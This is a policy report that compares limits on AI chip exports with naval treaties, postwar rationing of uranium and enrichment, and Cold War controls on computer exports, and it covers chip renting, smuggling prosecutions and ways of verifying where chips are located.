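The treaty largely stopped the race in battleships. In the rest of the 1920s, the five countries laid down only two, both of which the treaty specifically allowed Britain. But it put no ceiling on the total tonnage of smaller warships, which could each displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches. The navies responded by building cruisers up to those limits. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a ceiling for cruisers. A treaty signed in London in 1930 set one, but France and Italy did not accept it.

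The Washington Naval Treaty set separate tonnage limits for aircraft carriers, but it counted a ship as a carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons. Japan therefore planned the carrier Ryūjō at about 8,000 tons to keep it outside those limits. The London treaty closed the gap before the ship was finished.

Measuring tonnage caused trouble too. Navies had used different definitions, so the treaty introduced a "standard displacement" that included crew, ammunition and stores but left out fuel, which suited navies that had to carry a lot of fuel across oceans. The United States listed its converted carriers Lexington and Saratoga at the maximum of 33,000 tons each, leaving out up to 3,000 tons of extra protection. It relied on a clause that allowed such additions to existing capital ships, but it was debatable whether the clause covered new carriers.

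Some governments gave false figures. Italy declared its Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, but they displaced more than 11,000. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and Britain reportedly found out only in 1936, when one of them, the Gorizia, needed repairs at Gibraltar.

A limit on compute has most of the same weak points as the naval limits. TPP leaves out memory and networking, much as standard displacement left out fuel, and chips just below the threshold are the equivalent of 10,000-ton cruisers. Substitution is probably a worse problem for compute, because enough weaker chips can do much of the work of stronger ones, while a group of cruisers could not do a battleship's job. But the United States can refuse to supply more chips to a country or company that cheats, whereas the navies built their own ships.

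### Renting in Southeast Asia

Renting chips abroad is the largest documented workaround, and it was legal for most of its history. Garcia Herrero writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that Chinese companies dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented compute.

The New York Times counted 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and found that companies with Chinese customers or part-Chinese ownership had built at least 29 of them. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the analysis, which also found that American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with such ties by the end of September 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba are among the customers. The count shows that such ties were common, but gives little indication of how much compute Chinese developers rented, since one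 Chinese customer was enough to put a data centre among the 29.

The best-known supplier is Megaspeed International, based in Singapore. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across the region and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If that allegation is true and the chips went without a licence, this was smuggling. Renting out chips that stayed in Malaysia, however, was the kind of business BIS had said since 2009 that it did not control.

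The renting complied with the rules as written but defeated much of their purpose. The fault was in the rules, which BIS changed in November 2026.

A share limit would not have solved this problem, because an American cloud company could keep 95% of its chips in the United States, as the government wished, and still rent the other 5% to customers from Beijing.

### Resale and smuggling

Press reports also describe a route that starts inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies based there had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. No court has ruled on these findings, and some of the deals may have been legal.

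The report points to a possible weakness in the November 2026 rule's exemption for buyers with American headquarters. BIS treats a company with a Chinese parent as Chinese in much of its rulebook, so the exemption may not help a Chinese company's subsidiary. But a California company whose Chinese owners are private individuals has no Chinese parent and could be harder to exclude.

The evidence about smuggling is stronger, because some defendants have pleaded guilty. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds that five federal prosecutions have several things in common, including companies that looked legitimate, stops in Southeast Asia and false labels. The table shows some of the main cases.

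| Defendants | Alleged or admitted amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips, October 2024 to May 2025 | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Two businessmen linked to the same investigation | Not stated for each man | Charged, late 2025 |
| Three men linked to Super Micro, a server maker | $2.5 billion of servers bought in 2024–25, many allegedly sent to China | One guilty plea, October 2026; charges against two others |
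| Owner of a California technology company | Over $300 million of servers | Arrested, autumn 2026 |

In what looked like an ordinary domestic sale, Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million, according to The Wire China's report on the plea agreement. Lenovo says that Hsu falsified the paperwork, and the court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part. The total in the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* covers chips that Hsu and others exported "and attempted to export", so some may not have left the country. Officials seized more than $50 million of chips in the wider investigation.

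False domestic sales are a particular problem for limits set as percentages. For example, the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps shipments to China at 50% of the number of chips shipped to customers "for end use in the United States". If a manufacturer unknowingly counts 7,000 chips smuggled to China as American sales, the legal ceiling for China rises by 3,500. China could then receive another 3,500 chips legally, on top of the 7,000 smuggled ones.

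The Super Micro case is much larger. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final user of $2.5 billion of servers and sent many of them on to China. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers went there in a few weeks of April and May 2025. At the price per chip in Hsu's case, $2.5 billion would buy about 110,000 GPUs, a sixth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all compute smuggled to China through 2025. The conversion is rough, and some of the servers may have gone elsewhere.

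One of the three men, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The third man was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Sun's plea does not prove the case against the other two.

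In the fourth case, prosecutors have so far made only accusations. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest.

It is hard to say how much the new licence requirements will reduce smuggling. People who lie on shipping forms can also lie on licence applications, though a licence at least gives officials a list of chips to look for. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence of diversion and did not show that new licences would work better than enforcing the old controls.

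### Checking where chips are

To count compute by location, a government needs a list of chips and their first owners, reports whenever a chip moves, and a way to check those reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, whereas one training run can now be split across many modest sites.

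Inspections need no new technology. Inspectors would visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. But a weak inspection can fail, as the Super Micro case shows. Prosecutors say the defendants displayed thousands of non-working replica servers for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations. Inspectors who only count boxes and labels can miss replicas, but they would probably detect them by running a calculation on a random sample of servers.

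Inspections also take a lot of staff if they have to cover small sites. Inspectors who looked only for giant campuses would miss a training run split across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that sites with around 5,000 chips could join in a large run. A developer would need about 75 such sites to repeat Grok 4's run in 90 days, allowing for the efficiency lost by splitting it.

The alternative is to check a chip's location by timing its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in fibre, so a round trip within 5 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 500 km away. Even with a radio link, in which signals travel at nearly the full speed of light, the chip could be no more than 750 km away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could therefore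 rule out that the chip is in China, which is well over 1,000 km away.

Delay gives only a maximum distance, however. Singapore and southern Malaysia are about a kilometre apart, so delay could not show which of them a chip was in, and a country quota would depend on knowing that. Chips at their declared location can also look too far away, because cable routes and equipment add delay, as in Nvidia's test between Chicago and Virginia. Inspectors would therefore need servers near every large data centre to avoid false alarms.

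Scher and Thiergart regard theft of the secret key as the main security problem. Someone who extracted it could have a computer in Malaysia answer on behalf of a chip in China. The two researchers expect chips to need better protection against tampering first. A chip that is switched off or disconnected also sends no reply, and officials would have to decide whether to treat a missing reply as a fault or a warning.

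US law has moved slowly. Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements on verifying location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed making location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips. According to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026), lawmakers were pushing in November 2026 to include several export control measures in the annual defence bill. Meanwhile BIS relies mainly on licences, company reports and occasional inspections.

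Nvidia disclosed in December 2025 that it had developed optional software that could estimate a chip's location from signal delays, starting with its Blackwell generation. An honest operator could use it to show that its chips had not moved, but a smuggler would not install it. The software would therefore help against smuggling only if sellers refused new chips to customers who could not account for their old ones. That could be a strong incentive, because data centre companies need new chips every year. At recent growth rates, a requirement on new chips would cover more than half of all compute within a year.

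Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to make the location of chips matter less. Chips would be in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group but only enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text. Chips abroad could then serve users but could not efficiently join an ordinary large training run. They could still generate answers for reinforcement learning, because those answers are also text.

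Customers in China rented chips in Southeast Asia. Even perfect location checks would not have exposed this, because the chips were in the data centres where their owners said they were.

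## What happened when the United States rationed uranium and enrichment among its allies?

The allies got what they wanted despite rationing. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, six years after Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing atomic information with it. In 1974 the US government stopped taking new orders to enrich uranium for reactors, and by the end of the decade two European groups were selling enrichment themselves. In both cases the allies had started their own projects before the United States cut back, and rationing probably sped up or redirected those projects.

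### Buying up the world's uranium

Roosevelt and Churchill merged their countries' bomb projects in the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. They promised not to use atomic weapons against each other, and to get each other's consent before using them against anyone else or passing on information about them. Britain also gave the United States a veto over Britain's postwar industrial and commercial uses of atomic energy.

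The United States and Britain both needed uranium, and the richest known source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. In June 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust to buy ore jointly, and that September they signed an agreement with Belgium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, also chaired the Trust. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, estimated that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of the uranium output of all the countries then producing it.

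During the war, all of the Trust's ore went to the United States, which left Britain without a reserve. The State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*, which the committee discussed in April 1946, proposed giving half the ore to the United States and half to Britain and Canada, because they split the Trust's costs that way. The governments agreed on an equal division later that year, but the arrangement worked badly. British files from 1947, described by the online archive History Commons, contain complaints that the Americans were slow to send the uranium and reports that both countries were stockpiling it.

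The US Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. According to State Department minutes, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the British and Canadians in February 1947 that the act barred any exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective safeguards against destructive uses existed. Britain had seats on the committee that rationed the ore, but it could not change the American law that cut off the information.

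### The bargain of January 1948

By the end of 1947 the United States was running short of uranium ore, and Britain had more than it could use. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) record Acheson's successor, Robert Lovett, telling the British that an agreement on raw materials was of "real and urgent importance". He also wanted to settle it before it came up in Congress's debate on aid for Europe.

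The three governments reached a deal on 7 January 1948. The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948) set out how much uranium each side needed:

| Purpose | United States, tons | Britain, tons |
|---|---|---|
| Running the programme | 2,547 in each of 1948 and 1949 | 600 by the end of 1949, for two reactors |
| Ore being processed | 2,800 | 770 |
| Reserve | 2,547, falling to 2,176 | 660 |

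Under the deal, the United States would get all the Congo's uranium ore from 1948 and 1949, and could draw on unallocated ore stored in Britain if that was not enough. In return, the deal cancelled most of the earlier agreements, including the American veto over British industry, and the United States agreed to share information in some technical areas as far as its law allowed. But Britain also lost the promise that the bomb would not be used without its consent.

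This was a good deal for the United States. An official of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme, said that without the deal the AEC would have had to close some operations.

### Was Britain short of ore or of knowledge?

Britain had enough ore for its atomic programme. In March 1948 it told the State Department that it had been working on atomic weapons since early 1947, and a few months later AEC staff who had visited Britain reported that it was preparing to produce plutonium. An American defence official asked whether British bombs would use up ore that the United States wanted. The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948) record the AEC's reply that the allocations already covered every part of the British programme. Lovett said the United States had achieved its aims on raw materials "most handsomely",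 and saw no reason to change the arrangement.

The allocations kept Britain dependent on regular American agreement for its uranium. Minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), archived by the advocacy group ICAAD, show Britain asking for an interim allocation of 505 tons for 1950. But Britain was hardly short of uranium, since it had been able to lend its surplus to the United States two years earlier.

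Missing knowledge is a better explanation for the delay, though not the only one. Britain knew a lot about weapons because its scientists had helped design the first bombs at Los Alamos, but it knew much less about building and running large plutonium reactors. The nine areas of technical cooperation agreed in 1948 did not include weapons. The first British production reactor started in October 1950, and the bomb test followed two years later, about five and three-quarter years after the weapons work began. The Americans had needed about three years, but nearly 150,000 people had worked on their project, far more than postwar Britain could spare, so nobody can say with much confidence how many of the extra years were due to the American law.

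The law did not cause the British programme. State Department minutes from 1945, before the law passed, show that an American official expected Britain to ask for more ore because of a reactor it was planning. But the law made the programme more independent, because British engineers had to work out for themselves things they could otherwise have asked the Americans.

The 97% figure also meant less than it seemed to, because it covered only mines that were already producing, and other countries could open new ones. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 using uranium from its own territory and Eastern Europe. France, which was outside the Trust, opened mines at home and tested a bomb in 1960. *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery* (Montange 1986), a history by a lawyer who had advised uranium producers, reports that by the mid-1950s new discoveries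 in the United States could meet all the country's military needs. The AEC had also bought more than 100 million pounds of uranium from Canada and South Africa by the early 1960s, close to 20 times what it had needed in all of 1948.

The United States and Britain resumed full cooperation on nuclear weapons in 1958. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb the year before, so the United States had little left to protect by keeping it out.

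### Why the allies bought enrichment from the United States

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in an ordinary reactor. Most power reactors need 2–4%, and weapons need more than 90%. Enrichment raises the percentage, and plants charge for it in separative work units, which measure how much separation they do. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 100,000 units a year.

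The United States had built three large enrichment plants for its weapons programme, in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio. By the 1960s the armed forces needed only part of the plants' capacity. A 1964 law let the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) sell the rest from 1969, so a foreign power company could send its uranium to an American plant and get it back enriched.

The AEC had almost no competition. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 1975 that France and Britain could enrich only enough uranium for themselves, and that no other country was yet exporting on a large scale, although the Soviet Union had begun offering enrichment at slightly lower prices. The American terms were also generous. Under the contracts introduced in 1966, a customer could buy as much enrichment as its reactor turned out to need, with no minimum, at a ceiling price of $30 per unit that rose only with the cost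 of power and labour. Montange points out that utilities care a lot about reliable supply, because a reactor is useless without fuel and the fuel costs little compared with the reactor.

GAO thought that being the dominant supplier not only earned the United States revenue but also let it influence other countries' nuclear policies, and especially discourage them from building weapons. A customer's government first had to sign a cooperation agreement with the United States, which let Washington attach conditions.

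### How the contracts tightened in 1973

In 1973 the AEC expected American nuclear capacity to reach 1.2 million megawatts by 2000. It thought the country would need six more enrichment plants by 1985 and wanted private companies to build them. To find out how much demand there really was, and to make customers share the risk, it replaced the flexible contracts with much stricter ones. A customer now had to:

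- sign eight years before the first delivery
- commit itself for at least ten years
- pay a charge if it cancelled
- accept whatever price the AEC's costs required, with no ceiling.

Customers who needed their first fuel between July 1978 and June 1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign.

At first the Europeans were not interested. They wanted to stay free to buy from European plants as soon as those opened, and few of their power companies had firmly committed to building reactors for those years. On 30 May 1974 the AEC's Brussels office expected requests for only seven reactors, but a month later it had requests for 33. GAO could not fully explain the change, but suggested that the oil crisis had sped up nuclear programmes and that buyers had begun to doubt whether the European plants would open on time.

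For power companies, waiting had also become riskier than ordering too much enrichment. At the AEC's price of $42.10 per unit, enrichment for a 1,000-megawatt reactor cost about $4.2 million a year, while the reactor itself cost hundreds of millions. A company that thought it might build a reactor had good reason to reserve fuel for it. Montange concludes that the new contracts created a "massive artificial demand".

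### Why new orders stopped in 1974

The AEC measured its commitments by the size of the reactors it had promised to fuel:

| At 30 June 1974 | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Contracts already signed | 273,000 |
| Requests pending | 91,000 |
| Total | 364,000 |
| Most that the plants could supply | 320,000 |

The AEC's rules did not allow it to sell more than it could produce, so it stopped signing contracts in June 1974 while officials worked out who should get the remaining capacity. The usual principle of first come, first served would have given Japan 25 of the 27 contracts it had requested, and Western Europe one of the 33 it had requested. Officials decided this was unfair and moved six of Japan's contracts to other applicants. France and Germany each got two, Spain got one, and the last went to Puerto Rico, which would otherwise have been the only American applicant without a firm contract.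 During the suspension, the AEC signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Nixon had promised them fuel.

In August the AEC gave firm contracts to all 15 American applicants and 33 foreign ones. The other 45 foreign applicants got contracts that depended on American regulators approving plutonium as a reactor fuel, which would have freed some enrichment capacity. Nixon promised to supply those applicants even if the regulators refused. The AEC then stopped taking orders and left later customers to private companies.

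No private plant was ready to take those orders. The State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* describes the most advanced proposal, a plant that would produce 9 million units a year, cost nearly $3 billion and open in the early to mid-1980s. By early 1975, two of the three companies behind it had left, mainly for financial reasons. The United States accepted no new orders for about five years, according to a 1979 memo from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC.

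The United States stopped taking new enrichment orders because its existing contracts had committed all of its capacity on paper. It was not trying to punish anyone, and it did not cut off existing customers. Power companies cancelled or delayed many of the reactors, so much of the promised fuel was never needed. By 1985, non-communist countries used about 22 million units of enrichment a year and had access to capacity for 41.5 million. The AEC had turned customers away because of a forecast that was too high by a factor of about ten.

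### Urenco and Eurodif

Two European groups took much of the enrichment business. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco under a 1970 treaty. It used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotopes, and its first commercial plants opened in the second half of the 1970s. France owned more than half of the other group, Eurodif, and Spain, Italy, Belgium and Iran owned the rest. Eurodif used gaseous diffusion, as the American plants did, and started production in southern France in 1979.

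In the early 1970s, the United States supplied nearly all the enrichment that non-communist countries bought from abroad. GAO's *Uranium Enrichment Policies and Operations* (1977) found that American plants still served most foreign reactors, but one of its planning cases assumed that the United States would supply only 35% of the foreign market in future. GAO's *The U.S. Uranium Enrichment Services Program* (1984) described a "steady deterioration" of the American programme.

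A rough estimate from Montange's figures is that American plants sold about 12 million units of enrichment in 1985, a little over half of the market. They could produce around 27 million, but about 14.6 million of that was unused, or three quarters of the 19.5 million units of spare capacity. The sales include those to American power companies, which still bought most of their enrichment from their own government, so the US share of foreign sales must have been lower.

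Cost had become a problem for American enrichment as well. In 1984 the US government promised to charge no more than $135 per unit of enrichment, when Urenco's costs were about $90. Breakthrough Journal's *Don’t Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* says that centrifuges used about 90% less electricity than the old American plants. The last of those plants closed in 2013, leaving Urenco's plant in New Mexico as the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States.

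### Did the 1974 closing create the competition?

Montange writes in one place that the United States forced foreign governments to develop competing plants when it stopped taking orders. In another he says that the loss of the monopoly was perhaps inevitable and that American policy hastened it. The second explanation fits the dates better. Urenco was four years old when the orders stopped, and in March 1974 the European buyers GAO described were already holding back because both groups had firm plans to build plants.

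The closing still helped the new plants by giving customers a reason to sign with them and governments a reason to pay for them. By July 1974, when a British minister answered questions in Parliament about the American cutback, the European Communities had adopted a resolution on providing their own enrichment capacity (Hansard, 1974). GAO thought the oil embargo had led other countries to look for new suppliers, and that the AEC's announcement "may have further encouraged" them.

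Later American policy added to the damage. In 1979 NRC staff wrote that Europeans saw US requirements as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive", and so might turn to their own suppliers. By then the government had softened its contracts. An official told the NRC that the 1973 contracts had put the risk on the customer, while the version introduced in 1978 shared it between the customer and the government. The change came too late to stop the Europeans from building their own plants, which were already finished or nearly finished.

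Europe took most of a decade to get from the treaty that founded Urenco to large-scale production. That was fairly quick, since GAO estimated that building a single new American plant would take about eight years. It helped that Britain and France already knew how to enrich uranium, and that American contracts kept European reactors supplied while the new plants were being built.

### How well the comparison with chips works

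The supply of leading AI chips is at least as concentrated as the supply of uranium or enrichment was. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so the United States depends on another government for something it then rations. This makes chips more like ore from the Belgian Congo than like enrichment. In March 1948 a State Department official warned that the United States could lose its supply of ore if Belgium's government fell. The United States responded by offering Belgium talks on radioactive isotopes and atomic power.

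A new chip factory takes years to build, as an enrichment plant did, so the officials who impose a limit may have left office before a competitor appears. The United States decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it, which was too soon to tell whether the rule's ceilings would have pushed customers towards other suppliers.

But replacing American chips is harder than replacing American enrichment. A unit of enrichment from Urenco was as good as one from Tennessee, and remained so. The speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, if a competitor took eight years to match one of today's chips, its chip would be about 50 times slower than Nvidia's newest. The newcomers to enrichment in the 1970s also had better technology than the established supplier, whereas in chips the established supplier is improving fastest. A later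 section covers current attempts to replace American chips.

Security of supply is also more expensive in AI than in nuclear power. European power companies could pay extra for European enrichment with little effect on the price of electricity. In Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt cluster, the racks of chips account for more than 60% of the cost, so it is expensive for a developer to switch to worse chips to gain independence.

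Another difference is that stockpiled chips lose most of their value for frontier training within a few years, even if they all still work, whereas the ore Britain had in store in 1948 was just as useful in 1952. Cutting off new chips should therefore have an effect much sooner than cutting off uranium, and leave an ally less time to build an alternative. Limits on exports of fast computers are a closer match in this respect, since computers also went out of date quickly.

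The other large difference is that chips can be used remotely. Uranium ore had to reach the country that wanted to use it. Enrichment was closer to cloud computing, because foreign customers paid to use plants that stayed in the United States. But the fuel still had to be shipped back, and a typical reactor needed a new load about every 18 months. Each shipment gave the United States a chance to enforce its conditions. A developer that rents chips abroad can download the finished model and keep it even if the provider later cuts off access, though it would then need other chips to run the model or train the next one.

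## What happened when exports of fast computers were limited?

Export limits on fast computers delayed some buyers, but ordinary computers soon became fast enough to reach the limits. In the 1960s the United States refused to license a large computer for France's nuclear weapons laboratory. France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968 while the ban on sales to the laboratory still applied. In the 1990s the US government set limits by speed and by country, and between 1999 and 2002 it raised one of the main limits 27-fold.

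### The computer France could not buy

Weapons designers use fast computers to simulate explosions. *Tera La saga des supercalculateurs*, published by the French Atomic Energy Commission, explains that the software divides a weapon into small cells and time into short steps, then calculates each step from the one before. With 1,000 cells along each side, going from one dimension to two multiplies the computing needed by 1,000, and going to three multiplies it by 1,000 again. Once nuclear reactions start, the software may also have to track about 10,000 quantities in every cell.

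In 1964 the American company Control Data introduced the CDC 6600, the fastest computer of its time. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, was interested in the machine. The CEA ran both the country's civil nuclear research and its weapons laboratory.

The White House had just set out its policy on French nuclear weapons in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), which opposed new nuclear forces outside NATO's control. It told agencies to block any help, including equipment sales, with French warheads or strategic missiles if it would significantly affect "timing, quality or costs" or mark the United States as a major supplier. Other cooperation with France could continue.

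Officials therefore had to judge how much each sale would help France's nuclear weapons program. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Rusk replied to a November 1964 letter about two proposed computer sales. He asked whether blocking them would hinder France enough to justify interfering with trade, but put off answering. He was more willing to send France 63 kilograms of uranium-235, because refusing would cause only minor technical inconvenience and would look like breaking a 1959 agreement, whereas no such agreement covered computers.

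The United States then refused the licence. *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013) dates the refusal to May 1965, while *Les chaotiques débuts de la recherche informatique* (Beltran and Griset, 2006) describes a refusal in May 1966.

In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise that let the CEA's civil side, but not its weapons division, buy large American computers. According to Mounier-Kuhn, the civil side got a CDC 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 the next year. By 1969 France had 148 large computers, more than any other country except the United States.

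The ban probably did not slow the French hydrogen bomb by much. In *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, which draws on Billaud's own part in the project, Billaud and Journé report that French authorities did not support research on thermonuclear weapons until 1966, and that a tip from a foreign source hastened success. The tip suggests that the designers had been missing an idea as well as computing power.

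### The French computer programme

In July 1966 the French government launched Plan Calcul, a programme to build up a national computer industry. It led to a new manufacturer, CII, and a research institute, IRIA.

Historians treat the American refusal as one cause among several. Beltran and Griset write that it inflamed opinion when de Gaulle's moves to leave NATO's military command had already damaged relations. They also point to the dominance of American companies and to General Electric's takeover of Bull, the leading French computer maker. Officials were already discussing a research institute in February 1966, so if the refusal came that May, it added urgency to existing plans.

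CII's products also suggest that replacing the CDC 6600 wasn't the main aim. Mounier-Kuhn describes a programme centred on medium-sized business computers, with only very vague plans for a large scientific one. According to Mounier-Kuhn's *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions*, the CEA insisted on the most powerful machines available, whoever made them. This made the CEA, which had been refused a computer, one of the organisations least willing to buy the French alternative.

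France did more to secure its own supply 30 years later. After it stopped nuclear testing in 1996, it needed simulations to check its weapons. The CEA worked with a French manufacturer to design supercomputers that it could use "sans entraves" (without hindrance), and credits this programme with reviving the French supercomputer industry. The computing power available to weapons designers grew 500,000-fold in about 20 years. However, one of the machines, Tera1000-2, used Intel processors, so the programme made France less dependent on American computer makers, but it still relied on American chips.

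### How the ban wore away

The United States relaxed the ban as France's weapons improved. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971) loosened the restrictions on advanced computers. A few weeks later, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1971), Kissinger told departments to ask France for special assurances only if a computer could move more than 200 million bits per second internally. He also asked for a review of how to measure performance.

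France then ordered a CDC 7600, the successor to the 6600, for the weapons division itself. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt explain that Kissinger had told the French in 1974 that he would view a request sympathetically. IBM found out and protested, since officials had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden. The licence stalled because the only written guidance was the 1964 memorandum and the Debré–Fowler compromise. Some officials wanted France to sign the treaty limiting nuclear tests in return, but Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought one computer was far too small an inducement.

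In 1976 Kissinger recommended approving the export to France. He wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* that a refusal might slow the French but would not stop them, and might make them combine several less advanced American computers they already had. By 1980–81 the French weapons division was using Control Data supercomputers, according to a researcher's recollections published by LESIA, a laboratory of the Paris Observatory. In the 1990s, buyers combined less advanced computers on a much larger scale than Kissinger had described.

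### Limits by speed

The United States also limited computer exports to Communist countries. From 1949 it coordinated these controls with its allies through a committee called CoCom. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* links CoCom's history to today's chip controls. The limits rose as computers improved. In the 1970s, for example, the president quadrupled the maximum speed of computers that exporters could sell under a simplified procedure, according to *U.S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries*, a memorandum the State Department later published.

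Historians disagree about how well the export limits worked. Leese (2023) argues that the embargo put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage, and that it bought and stole computer technology instead of creating its own. *From CoCom to Dot-Com* finds that the policy's effect is hard to determine.

By the 1980s only American and Japanese companies made the fastest computers, so an American export ban could have shifted sales to Fujitsu, Hitachi or NEC. In the mid-1980s the two governments agreed to control supercomputer exports together, and in 1991 they agreed on more detailed rules. Buyers in many countries had to accept conditions on who could use a machine and for what. This was close to the easiest case for joint export control, because only two governments had to coordinate.

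The export limits encouraged India to build a competing supercomputer. India wanted a powerful Cray supercomputer in the 1980s, but the United States would sell it only a smaller one, for weather forecasting. In 1988 India set up its own supercomputing centre, C-DAC, which completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991. The machine combined many transputers, small British processors designed to work together.

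From 1991 officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The US–Japanese threshold for a supercomputer was 195 MTOPS at first and 1,500 from 1994. When several identical processors shared one memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75%:

MTOPS = P × (1 + 0.75 × (n − 1))

where P is the rating of one processor and n is the number of processors. A machine with 15 processors rated at 600 each therefore had 6,900 MTOPS. If someone connected 15 separate computers with an ordinary office network, the formula did not add them together at all.

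### The country groups of 1995

In October 1995 President Clinton divided the world into four groups:

- The first group was 28 countries, including most of Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. Exporters needed no licence.
- The second was 106 countries, including most of Latin America, South Korea and Poland. Exporters needed a licence only for very fast machines.
- The third was 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The limits were lower, and lowest for military buyers.
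- The fourth was seven countries, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea, which could get almost nothing.

The AI Diffusion Rule's country groups look a lot like those in the 1995 system, but that system had no country quotas or share limits. It restricted the speed of each machine, so a buyer in India could import any number of computers just below the threshold.

The table shows the speeds above which exporters needed a licence.

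| Announced | Second group, MTOPS | Third group, military buyers | Third group, civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | merged with the first group | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | no separate group | 190,000 | 190,000 |

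The limits did not change for nearly four years, then rose five times in two and a half years. In 1997, Congress had slowed changes by requiring the president to report on any increase for the third group and then wait 180 days. It also required exporters to give notice before sending that group any computer above 2,000 MTOPS.

Sales to known nuclear weapons laboratories needed a licence even for slower computers. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs* describes an application to send an IBM computer of just 780 MTOPS to Arzamas-16, where the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally selling computers to the same laboratory and paid a fine of $8.5 million. Such penalties deterred companies from making illegal sales but did not recover the computers already sold.

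### Why the thresholds failed to hold

The simplest problem was that ordinary computers got faster, until the limits covered machines that officials had not set out to control. Apple's Power Mac G4, a 1999 desktop computer for designers and photographers, was above 2,000 MTOPS, so Apple could not ship it freely to the third group. Apple advertised this by showing the computer surrounded by tanks.

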